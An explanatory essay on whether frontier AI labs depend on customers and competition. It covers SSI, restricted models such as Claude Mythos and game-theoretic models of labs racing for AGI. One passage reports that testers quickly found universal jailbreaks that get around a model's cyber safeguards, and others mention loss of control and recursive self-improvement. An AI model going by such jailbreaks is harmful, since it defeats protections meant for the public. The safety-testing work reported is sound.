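He is looking for an idea about how models generalize, or use what they have learned in new situations. He says they do this dramatically worse than people. He compares a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for 100 hours, also does very well, and will probably have the better career. A lab that learned how to build a model like the second student might achieve more with a few chips than its rivals do with many.

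Patel pointed out that the transformer became famous only as researchers tested it with more and more compute. A lab with 50 promising ideas and few chips may not be able to tell which one is the next transformer. Sutskever agreed about the history and accepted that much more compute helps for building the best system, as opposed to proving that an idea is right. This is a large concession, because SSI does want to build the best system eventually.

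### Showing people the AI

When Patel asked whether SSI still planned a straight shot to superintelligence, Sutskever said "Maybe." One reason to change the plan was that superintelligence might take a long time. He guessed that a system that learns as well as a human, and becomes superhuman as a result, was 5 to 20 years away. He called this reason pragmatic, presumably in part because a company would have to pay its bills for up to 20 years without a product, though he didn't say how it could.

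Sutskever's other reason was that people need to see powerful AI to understand it. He said that watching an AI do something is "incomparable" to reading an essay about what AI will do. He thinks that even most people who work on AI can't imagine much stronger systems, because these would be too different from the ones they use every day. He had therefore come to put more weight on deploying AI gradually and in advance. He also predicted that once AI feels powerful, governments and the public will want to act, and AI companies will become much more "paranoid" about safety.

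Patel also argued that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them, and that it isn't obvious why AI should be different. Sutskever replied that even a straight shot would include a gradual release, so the question is what the lab releases first. That brings him closer to OpenAI's policy, but if the first release is already better than people at most things, nobody will have practised on anything weaker from that lab.

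The worry about time is the only reason for SSI to need revenue. A lab can show people a powerful AI through a demonstration or a small trial, without selling it.

### A superintelligence that learns at work

Sutskever also imagines that the superintelligence a lab releases would be like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who doesn't know very much and has to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Its deployment would include a period of trial and error. In his view, the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) makes people imagine a finished mind that can already do every job, but even humans start with a foundation of skills and learn the rest as they go.

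By the usual definition, this system wouldn't be a superintelligence when its developers finished it. It would have to become one by working. A lab might therefore discover the learning method without customers and still need a great many employers to use the AI. Reed reaches a similar conclusion from an argument about practice, but doubts a lab could discover the method without varied real problems to test it on.

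Patel extended the idea, suggesting that copies of the model could do different jobs across the economy and the lab could merge what they learned into one model. Humans can't combine their learning this way. The merged model could do every job, so it would in effect be superintelligent even if AI never sped up AI research. Patel asked whether broad deployment would then cause an intelligence explosion.

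Sutskever, answering a slightly different question, thought very rapid economic growth was possible but didn't know how rapid. He expected a strong push to use such an efficient AI worker, but said that the world is big, its parts move at different speeds, and regulation might hinder its use.

They also disagreed about who would benefit. Patel suggested that the first company with such a learner could put a copy in every job and take most of the gains. Sutskever expected rivals to catch up, lower prices and specialize, so that one company's AI might be the best at litigation and another's at something else. Each company would have spent so much on learning its own field that the others wouldn't want to start learning it from scratch. He called Patel's objection valid, but had a "strong intuition" that things wouldn't go that way. Still, a company that can merge everything its copies learn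 doesn't seem to need to specialize.

Customer objections would probably be the first obstacle to merging copies of a model. Labs' standard terms keep most business data out of training. A copy that had worked at a bank for a year would contain the bank's confidential information, and merging it with a copy at a rival bank could pass that information on. Customers might accept this for a low enough price, or researchers might find a way to merge skills without the confidential facts, but neither looks easy at present.

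On this view of superintelligence, broad deployment is the last stage of development, and it could be necessary even for a lab that had reached that stage without selling anything.

### Eight billion dollars and no product

SSI has had little trouble finding investors. According to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), it raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, and $2 billion more in April 2025 at $32 billion. Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reported that Alphabet and Nvidia had invested by then.

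Nvidia invested in SSI again in July 2026. NVIDIA (2026) announced that its money and its new Vera Rubin chips would increase SSI's compute by an order of magnitude. SSI expects this to happen within 12 months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). The companies didn't publish the sum, but Verdict cites a Bloomberg report that it was $5 billion. Nvidia said it had seen some of SSI's closely guarded research before deciding, and Sutskever said SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". This fits what he told Patel about compute, since SSI had apparently proved something and now wanted to build it at full size.

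Nvidia had other reasons to invest. SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips, and The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* says the deal helps Nvidia compete with Google as a supplier. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) says SSI will probably pay the investment back by buying Nvidia's processors. Nvidia could therefore profit from the deal even if SSI never built a superintelligence. Nvidia also earned much of its money by selling chips for AI services that have customers, so some of the revenue from other companies' products has helped fund SSI, which has no product.

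SSI has raised billions of dollars without selling anything, but Anthropic, which has sales, has raised well over a hundred billion. In the spring of 2025, investors valued SSI at about half as much as Anthropic. By May 2026, Anthropic was worth about 30 times SSI's last known valuation (Nvidia may have paid a higher price that neither company disclosed) and had raised nearly 18 times as much in total. This comparison gives only a rough idea of how much investors will pay for a lab with no sales, because the companies differ in many other ways and hardly anyone outside SSI can judge its research.

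SSI has faced some commercial pressure even without a product. Meta tried to buy the company in 2025, and when Sutskever refused, Gross left to join Meta. In August 2026 Globes reported that some investors were thought to be pressing for progress towards a product. One investor, Gavin Baker of the Atreides fund, had said that SSI would launch its first language model within days. Others speculated that the model could change its own weights, the numbers that determine its responses, while reading a document. That would be a form of the on-the-job learning Sutskever had described.

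No launch followed. Rumours of a release in October also proved false, according to FutureSearch. As of 25 November 2026, SSI had released no model. FutureSearch also counts no product or paper in more than two years. It gives a 3 percent chance that SSI releases or announces anything before the end of 2026, and a 40 percent chance that SSI will still have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028.

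SSI is therefore good evidence that a famous researcher can fund a lab for years without customers. Only a small group of people know what it has built, so it doesn't yet show that such a lab can build a frontier model.

### Models that few people could use

Commercial labs have also developed models that most of their customers couldn't use. The best-known is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release to the public. According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, Anthropic said that AI could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give the model to organizations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

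In June and July the US government intervened in the release of three more models.

| Model | Who could use it at first | What happened next | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and over 40 other organizations | Anthropic invited about 150 more organizations | Anthropic's own concern about cyberattacks |
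| Claude Fable 5 | All customers for three days, then none | Anthropic had re-released it by late July | US export control directive |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A small group of vetted partners, then none | Anthropic restored access for some US organizations | Anthropic's own caution, then the same directive |
| GPT-5.6 | "Trusted partners" | OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, after about two weeks | US government request for time to assess it |

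The directive of 12 June told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, presumably because it could not quickly check its users' nationality. Researchers at Amazon had used Fable 5 to obtain information about carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic replied that other models, including its older Opus 4.8, could have supplied the same information. The suspension of Fable 5 lasted less than seven weeks. Mythos models stayed restricted for longer, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a later version, Mythos 5.1, that was still limited to a few vetted organizations.

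OpenAI's delay was shorter and had a clear use. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports that the UK AI Security Institute needed only hours to find universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6's cyber capabilities. Universal jailbreaks are prompts that get around a model's safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI says it dealt with the ones found here before the public release. A few expert testers can evidently find some serious faults without millions of customers, but they are less likely to find faults that ordinary people notice only after weeks of use.

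Anthropic kept improving its Mythos models while it limited who could use them. Mythos 5 was better than Mythos Preview at cybersecurity, biology and healthcare, and Mythos 5.1 improved further on the first two. This continued improvement is stronger evidence of development away from the market than the existence of an unreleased model, which proves very little because every lab finishes training a model before selling it. However, Anthropic was selling Fable models over part of the same period and may have learned from them, so it didn't develop the Mythos models in isolation.

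Anthropic could also afford to delay selling its best model. For about two months of the second quarter of 2026, its strongest announced model was not on general sale, and it was funding access for members of Glasswing, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic's revenue still more than doubled that quarter because customers were buying its other models. Holding back the strongest one might have cost it some sales, but perhaps not many, since it was short of chips anyway.

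### How far ahead the internal models are

The releases of 2026 give only a rough idea of how far public access lags behind what labs have. About two weeks passed between OpenAI's announcement of its work with the government on GPT-5.6 and the public release, and about two months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. These are minimum figures, because a lab's staff can use a model before the lab announces it. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model that it had no plans to release, so the lag for that model has no definite end.

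Competition probably limits how long a lab can comfortably hold back a model. In July, SpaceXAI and Meta released models that the Center for AI Safety judged comparable to versions of Claude and GPT from earlier in the year. If competitors are only months behind and a lab holds a model back for a year, customers may be able to buy something just as good elsewhere.

A lab can also use a model for its own research before releasing it to customers. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on its Recursive Self-Improvement Index, which measures how much a model can help build its successors.

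Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that independent testers examine powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could then block or deter the deployment of a model that failed. Keeping a model from the public removes much of the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons. But automated research happens inside the lab, so a ban that covered only public release would leave most of that danger in place.

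Mythos Preview is also a test of Sutskever's belief that people have to see powerful AI. Amodei writes that it "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and proved that AI models now matter to national strategy. He has an interest in saying so because he runs the company that made it, but the government's actions in June suggest that officials had reached a similar view. Anthropic had shown the model to at most about 200 organizations and published a 244-page description of it. This seems to have been enough to convince officials without a general release, although they had also had several years to get used to AI through ordinary chatbots.

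### The proofs of 2026

AI systems proved several famous mathematical results in the autumn of 2026. Of the three best-known, only one clearly came from a secret model far more advanced than anything on the market.

The clear case is a non-public Anthropic model used to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which is about how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that a start-up called Physical Superintelligence proved the conjecture in early November. Its research system was running the model and found the proof on the third day. A company outside Anthropic could use this model, so a non-public model isn't always an internal one.

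It is less clear whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, came from a model kept off the market. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, credits the proof to Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Claude first produced 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines. But Anthropic uses the name "Claude" for both the models it sells and those it keeps back, so customers may or may not have had access to the one that produced the proof. It may have been a model on sale, since Alpöge had announced in July that Fable, which the public could use, had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when equations built from polynomials can be reversed.

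A lab's lead over the public also depends partly on how many chips it can use on one problem. OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents to prove in 88 hours that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). It is again unclear from the public record whether customers could have used the same model. But even if they could, very few could have paid for that much work, which would take a single agent about a century.

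Credit for this result is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work, and says that Buckmaster's recent prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced its model. If the prompts had influenced it, this would be an example of a lab learning from a customer.

A computer can check proofs, so these results don't show that a lab could do as well without customers in a field such as business. They do show that labs will use a great deal of compute on work that few customers have asked for. This is only weak evidence against the idea that demand steers research, because solving a famous problem is also very good advertising.

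### Who paid for the unsold models

A lab doesn't need to sell a particular model to build it, use it or improve on it. But Anthropic and OpenAI built their restricted models with money from earlier products and from investors who had seen those products sell. Physical Superintelligence used a model that Anthropic had already built. If these labs had never sold anything, they would have needed another source of money for the chips, and we can't tell from their restricted models whether they would have found one.

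SSI is the exception, since it has no earlier sales to fund its work, but its investors still expect a return. When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said that it was focusing on research and that the answer "will reveal itself". People who invested billions of dollars on those terms are presumably counting on a very profitable product eventually, so SSI's pursuit of superintelligence still depends on the prospect of future customers.

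FutureSearch expects SSI to have a model as good as the frontier labs' around June 2030, without having shown the public anything before then. That would be the best evidence so far that a single lab can reach the frontier without selling products. It would be weaker evidence that the industry as a whole could do so, because SSI would have trained the model on chips that Nvidia developed for a market full of companies that sell AI.

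## Formal models and laboratory games of competing developers

Safe Superintelligence planned to move fast even though it had nothing to sell. Nobody can remove commercial competition from the real industry to measure how much it adds to the labs' speed, but economists can remove it in a model. They specify what each developer wants and could lose, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would do better by changing only its own. The results depend heavily on the assumptions, and different assumptions about safety can lead to opposite conclusions about competition.

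### Winning by being less careful

Most of the later models refer back to one by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and the outcome depends on these quantities:

- Capability is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. If μ is large, skill mostly decides the race. If it is small, a team can win by being careless.
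- Safety is how careful a team chooses to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.
- Enmity is how much a team minds losing, from 0 to 1. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity if another team's AI succeeds. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

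Suppose there are two teams, μ and enmity are both 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team lowers its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 51 percent. Winning is worth 0.8 more to it than losing, so this raises its expected utility by about 0.008. But the half of the time it would have won anyway, its wins are now slightly less safe, which lowers its expected utility by 0.005. The team therefore benefits from cutting safety. The other team has the same incentive, and both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent, and both teams are worse off than if both had been completely safe.

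The table uses their formulas to show the chance of disaster in some other cases, with μ still at 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous in all of these cases, but they can make it safer when skill matters much more and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 10 and enmity at 1, the chance of disaster is 1.3 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent for five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

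Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that learns it is weak knows that its best chance of winning is to take less care over safety. When everyone's capability is public, the leader also cuts safety if the runner-up is close behind. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead in capability chooses a safety level of only 0.3.

This model explains well how rivalry can reduce safety, but it isn't specific to commerce, since enmity could come from lost sales, national rivalry or personal dislike. The teams also choose their safety level once and can't react to each other afterwards, which strongly affects the result about information.

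### Racing for a prize that isn't worth having

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence first, while spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays arrival. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed, and the AI it eventually builds is more dangerous.

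They also identify a critical number of firms, above which a firm can expect to lose rather than gain from achieving AGI, but still races. Dziuda says this is "because other firms are racing," as quoted by UChicago Harris (2026), the university school where two of the economists work.

Suppose there are five equal firms and a 50 percent chance that AGI will be catastrophic, whichever firm builds it. A catastrophe costs every firm 100, and a success is worth 100 to the winner. A firm in the race expects to lose 50 from catastrophe and gain 10 from the prize, for a net loss of 40. A firm that drops out expects to lose the full 50. Each firm therefore does better by staying in, although all five would prefer that nobody raced. This resembles Elon Musk's remark that he would rather be a participant, and it means that a company can sincerely warn about a technology while building it. The company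 can also have selfish reasons to support a rule that binds everyone, because the rule would reduce the pressure on it.

Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety reverses at the critical number of firms. In an industry with few firms, according to UChicago Harris, a developer with more resources may spend more on safety as well as on capability. Limiting chips could then make AI more dangerous. This complicates the case for slowing the labs by restricting compute, though we would need an empirical estimate of the critical number to know whether the result applies to the five or so frontier labs.

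### Three labs, their chips and a prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan tries to put numbers on a race between three labs. The shares of a lab's compute that go to customers (i), capability research (x) and safety research (s) add up to 1:

i + x + s = 1

Capability, F, starts at 0, when AI can automate machine learning engineering. It reaches 1 when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In between, it grows at this rate:

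growth of F = φ(F) × √(x × K)

K is the lab's total compute, and φ(F) is research productivity, which increases tenfold along the way because better models help with the work.

The danger at any moment, λ, is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe would occur:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × growth of F] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the danger of having a model of capability F in use, and k(F) is the danger of moving on to a stronger one. S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the normal level adds about 1.03 to S, which reduces the danger at every later stage by 64 percent. Adding up λ over the whole period gives the cumulative danger, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

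Under the growth equation, halving a lab's research share delays it by only about four months because compute still doubles every six months. Research capacity grows as the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. At full speed, with half of compute going to research, the period takes 18 months, and the research accumulated in that time is proportional to 2^(18/12) − 1, or 1.83. If a lab halves its research share to 25 percent, its capacity falls by a factor of √2, so it has to run until the same expression reaches 1.83 × √2, or 2.59. Solving 2^(T/12) − 1 = 2.59 gives 22.1 months.

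In this model, each lab wants to survive, to arrive early and to win a commercial prize. The prize is worth three times what each surviving lab keeps whether or not it wins. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent if all three are level. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them.

| Case | Compute for capability research | Length of period | Probability of catastrophe |
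|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four labs race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The gap between 18 and 69 months arises because a lab that delays alone worsens its odds of winning the prize. If one racing lab arrives a month later, everyone's chance of survival rises by about 2.8 percent in relative terms (from 25 percent to 25.7 percent, for example). But the lab loses 0.25 percent of its expected payoff by waiting and another 2.5 percent from its worse odds. These losses cancel the gain, so the lab doesn't slow down. If all three labs wait a month, everyone's chance of survival rises by 8.3 percent and nobody's odds of winning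 change, so each lab loses only the 0.25 percent. The labs would therefore do better under a rule that made them all keep slowing down until another month's delay raised the chance of survival by no more than 0.25 percent.

The labs race because they are competing for a prize and because each counts only its own loss from a danger that also threatens the others. The contest's share of the problem depends on which cause is removed first, because the two multiply. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates gives three times as much weight to any reward for speed. If the prize first stopped depending on speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement that a common rule would bring. If each lab first had to count the full danger of its own research, the probability would fall to 33 percent, and ending the contest would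 then account for only 39 percent of the improvement. Gan reports that the contest's share averages 65 percent over the two orders.

### Publishing everything, or slowing down alone

Gan calculates that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone imposing it. No lab could get ahead, so moving faster wouldn't help it win the prize. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, so the lab would have to consider all the danger its research added.

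Complete and immediate publication is unlikely. A delay would restore part of the head start, labs could keep some research private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published. The model also leaves out the usual reason for expecting open research to be fast, since three labs that pool their findings advance no faster in it than one lab working alone. If François Chollet is right that secrecy slows everyone down, publication could end the contest and still bring superintelligence sooner.

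One lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If a single lab cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the reduction a common rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, expecting competitors to slow down if a firm can credibly commit to caution. In Gan's model, the response to a small cut depends on the size of the prize. With three labs, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each survivor keeps, and speed up if it is worth less than that. In the baseline it is worth exactly three times as much, so a small cut has no effect on rivals.

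Devoting more compute to safety doesn't remove the incentive to race either. If all labs raise safety's share of compute from 5 to 25 percent, they also increase capability research to 75 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. For the same reason, Gan doesn't expect the White House Accord, which calls for audits but doesn't limit speed, to slow the labs.

### Where the numbers come from

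The 75 percent probability of catastrophe and the 18-month period are both assumptions from the AI Futures Project. The 50 percent research share is also an input, because Gan chose how strongly a head start affects the prize so that racing labs would pick exactly that share. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain a race of that speed, but it can't show that labs race or how dangerous it is if they do.

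Gan's results change considerably when the assumed danger is lower. When Gan sets the probability of catastrophe at full speed to 25 percent, the common rule lowers it by 21 points instead of 69, and the contest explains 44 percent of the difference on average instead of 65. Below about 12 percent, labs in the model would race even without a contest, because impatience and the danger that falls on others would already push them beyond a 50 percent research share. People who think catastrophe is unlikely therefore can't use these results as evidence that competition is what makes labs hurry.

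For the question of products, the model's most important omission is customer revenue during the race. Labs earn nothing from customers, so they gain nothing by using compute to serve them. With four labs, research takes 95 percent of compute and safety takes the other 5, leaving none for customers. A real lab that did this would soon struggle to cover its operating costs.

Adding revenue could change the results in either direction. A lab that earned money from customers would have a reason to keep serving them, which would leave less compute for research. But better models also sell for more, and sales help to buy the next chips. This second effect matters particularly under the common rule, where a lab can finish with 0.06 percent of its compute devoted to research only because compute grows about 2,900-fold over 69 months. It is hard to see who would pay for so many chips if models improved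 that slowly. If compute grew more slowly, the labs would have to devote a larger share to research or wait even longer.

The model's equations would be the same if the "commercial" prize were a military advantage. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses similar reasoning about the United States and China. Each fears that the other will get there first, so each has a reason to skip safety testing. The model is better evidence about contests in which arriving early is an advantage than about selling AI assistants.

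### When rivals can respond

Each lab in Gan's model chooses one research share and keeps it. Real labs can watch each other and change course, and the threat to resume racing may be enough to keep a rival slow. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this possibility with two firms that can change their speed at any time.

Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger until the more advanced firm's technology passes the level of safety knowledge. Beyond that level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Unlike Gan's labs, these firms earn profits throughout, and each earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. "Pacing" means advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

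Among simple strategies, in which firms respond only to the current situation, racing is the only stable outcome if the danger is low. If the danger is high, pacing is stable and racing isn't. In between, both are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one numerical example, this middle range runs from 0.5 to 1.0, and the danger is 0.9. Two level firms each get 0.400 per unit of current profit if they pace together and 0.345 if they race, so both prefer pacing. But neither can bring it about alone, because a firm with a small lead that slows down briefly while its rival keeps racing gets only 0.340.

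This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects that description, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race and that those who recommend it may overestimate what the winner gets. If the danger is in the middle range, labs need confidence in each other more than they need punishment, but confidence won't help if the danger is low.

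"Low" here means low relative to profits, because the firms count a disaster only as lost income. Suppose racing together would make each firm's profits grow 20 percentage points a year faster than pacing. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, lasting restraint would then be possible only if a constant danger exceeded a rate of 0.2 a year, or about an 18 percent chance of disaster within a year. Most people would want the firms to slow down at a much lower risk. Faster-growing profits raise the threshold further, so in this model a lucrative market for better AI makes voluntary restraint harder to sustain.

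Faster safety progress helps because firms then give up less by waiting for it. If safety advances at 90 percent of the firms' top speed instead of 50 percent, with the same profits and a constant danger, the limits fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.1 and 0.2. But firms may still race if they expect each other to, even when safety research is nearly as fast as they are.

### Hidden models and untrustworthy rivals

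Firms can't respond to progress they don't see, and a lab's best model may stay internal for months. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival knows nothing about it. With the profits from their example and a constant danger of 0.9, a firm that continues pacing gets 0.400, while one that stops gets 0.345 if its rival notices at once. If the delay is very long, cheating becomes more profitable than continuing, at 0.417, because the firm builds a large lead before its rival reacts. An outside evaluator such as METR working inside the lab could shorten the delay, as could the lab reporting its internal progress.

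This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes a race more dangerous, but the developers in their model can do less with it. They choose their safety level once, so they can use information only to decide how much risk they need to take to win. Firms that can respond later can also use it to detect and respond to a rival that speeds up, which gives the rival a reason not to. Frontier labs release models every few months and watch each other closely, so they are more like these firms, at least until the last few months before a decisive advance.

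Transparency isn't always enough, however. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers firms that can stop developing stronger technology but never restart. Only this development is dangerous, so a firm that has stopped can keep selling what it already has. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and knows that the other is rational, the race ends at a definite point. If they find out too slowly, they may race until disaster strikes.

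They then let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. If trust is low, both firms are certain to race to disaster. If trust is intermediate, they might stop at once or race to the end. In this range, better monitoring can do harm at first. A firm that will quickly learn whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and see, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping first becomes attractive again only when detection is fast enough. For real labs, this suggests that inspections may work poorly if each lab believes that another would build superintelligence regardless of the consequences.

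### When competition increases safety spending

In all of these models, a developer can gain by being less safe. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) reaches a contrary result by looking at companies that build products on another company's model. In one example, competing travel agencies use a chatbot for customer service. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency may lose its reputation or pay a fine.

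The provider first decides how much to spend on making the model safe. The agencies then negotiate their fees, decide how much safety training to add themselves, and compete for customers. More training data reduces accidents, with diminishing returns, and fewer accidents lower an agency's costs.

Competition generally makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. Take two agencies whose services are moderately good substitutes, each with a cost of 0.40 per unit sold, where the highest price anyone would pay is 1. If better safety lowers one agency's cost to 0.38, Tsoy's formula for profits implies that it earns 9.1 percent more, before paying for the improvement, while its rival earns 2.2 percent less. The agency would be willing to spend up to 9.1 percent of its old profit on safety, although the two agencies' combined gain is only 6.9 percent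 of that profit, because part of its gain comes from attracting customers from its rival by being safer. If their services were very close substitutes, the agency would gain 12.5 percent and its rival would lose 5.4 percent.

The provider may spend too little on safety for a different reason. Its safety work helps every agency, but it has to bargain for a share and receives only part of the benefit. Tsoy also assumes that the agencies bear the cost of accidents, because the provider can't fully control how they use its AI. A legal minimum standard raises safety spending in Tsoy's model, but a very strict one could slow adoption or make the provider leave the market.

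The results differ mainly because of who is harmed by a failure and whether anyone notices it in time. An agency with an unsafe chatbot soon loses money, while its competitors keep operating. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at one lab destroys all of them, so being safer than a rival brings no commercial advantage. Customers can reward safety only if they can see it, or at least see the accidents. A business may be able to compare how often two chatbots give bad advice, but it can't compare the probability that two labs will lose control of a superintelligence. It would also have little reason to pay the safer lab more if the other could destroy both.

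The results of these models also depend on what a company gives up to be safe. Armstrong and colleagues subtract a team's safety from its score. In Tsoy's model, extra safety training costs money but doesn't make the chatbot less useful or delay its release. That assumption is plausible for training a model not to insult people, but less so for holding back a model for six months because nobody understands its goals.

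Tsoy's paper excludes catastrophic risks, and its main model has only one provider, so it doesn't contradict the racing models. It describes a different kind of safety and competition at a different level of the industry. A frontier lab corresponds to the provider, which may spend too little on safety. Even for the companies that use the provider's model, the result depends on failures being visible. El and Zou's simulated customers, for example, had to choose between sales pitches before they could discover that a claim was false.

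### People playing the race

People don't always behave as economic models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants play a simplified race. In each round, players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so players didn't know when it would end.

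*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes the family of models to which the game belongs. Two teams need a certain number of rounds to win a prize, and in each round they can follow or ignore safety precautions. In the experiment, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback. The risk rose in proportion to how often that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A player in the 60 percent group who chose Unsafe half the time therefore had a 30 percent risk.

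Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, and the data supported none of them. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk of a setback was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but people chose Unsafe frequently, and about equally often, in both groups. They also expected people who liked risk in a separate test to choose Unsafe more often, but found no significant relationship.

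The clearest other pattern in the 2,888 decisions, made by 338 people in 172 pairs, was imitation. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing it in the next round were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high, other things being equal. Players who chose Unsafe at the start also tended to choose it more often later, although the evidence for this was weaker in the fullest version of the analysis.

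The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player who was further ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The estimated effect was reversed for players who had just chosen Unsafe, who were slightly more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that people take risks when they fall behind, but much better evidence that they copy a rival who takes risks.

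Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. When success strongly affects what spreads, always choosing Unsafe does best at a maximum risk of 10 percent. At 60 percent, the best strategy is to start with Unsafe and then respond to the opponent, and at 90 percent it is to start with Safe and then respond to the opponent. In the version that best fits the participants' behaviour, there is much more randomness and success affects what spreads only very weakly. This version reproduces the broad pattern, but it is not strong evidence that people were following these strategies.

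Copying a rival's risky choices could turn one lab's early release into a general race. It also fits Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where firms race if they expect others to. But the participants made private choices in a short game, with no safety team, regulators or customers. Only the player who took the risks could suffer the setback, so the experiment leaves out the shared catastrophe that is central to most of the formal models. Every participant also had a rival and played under the same competitive rules, so the results cannot show how many would have chosen Unsafe without a rival.

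## The record of safety decisions under competition

Nearly every frontier lab has rivals, so nobody can observe how the same labs would behave without them. But outsiders can date and compare the safety decisions labs have made since 2023, including how many chips to give safety researchers, how long to test a model, when to hold one back and which promises to keep. Companies have named competitors as a reason for a few of these decisions, but rivalry is one of several possible causes of the rest.

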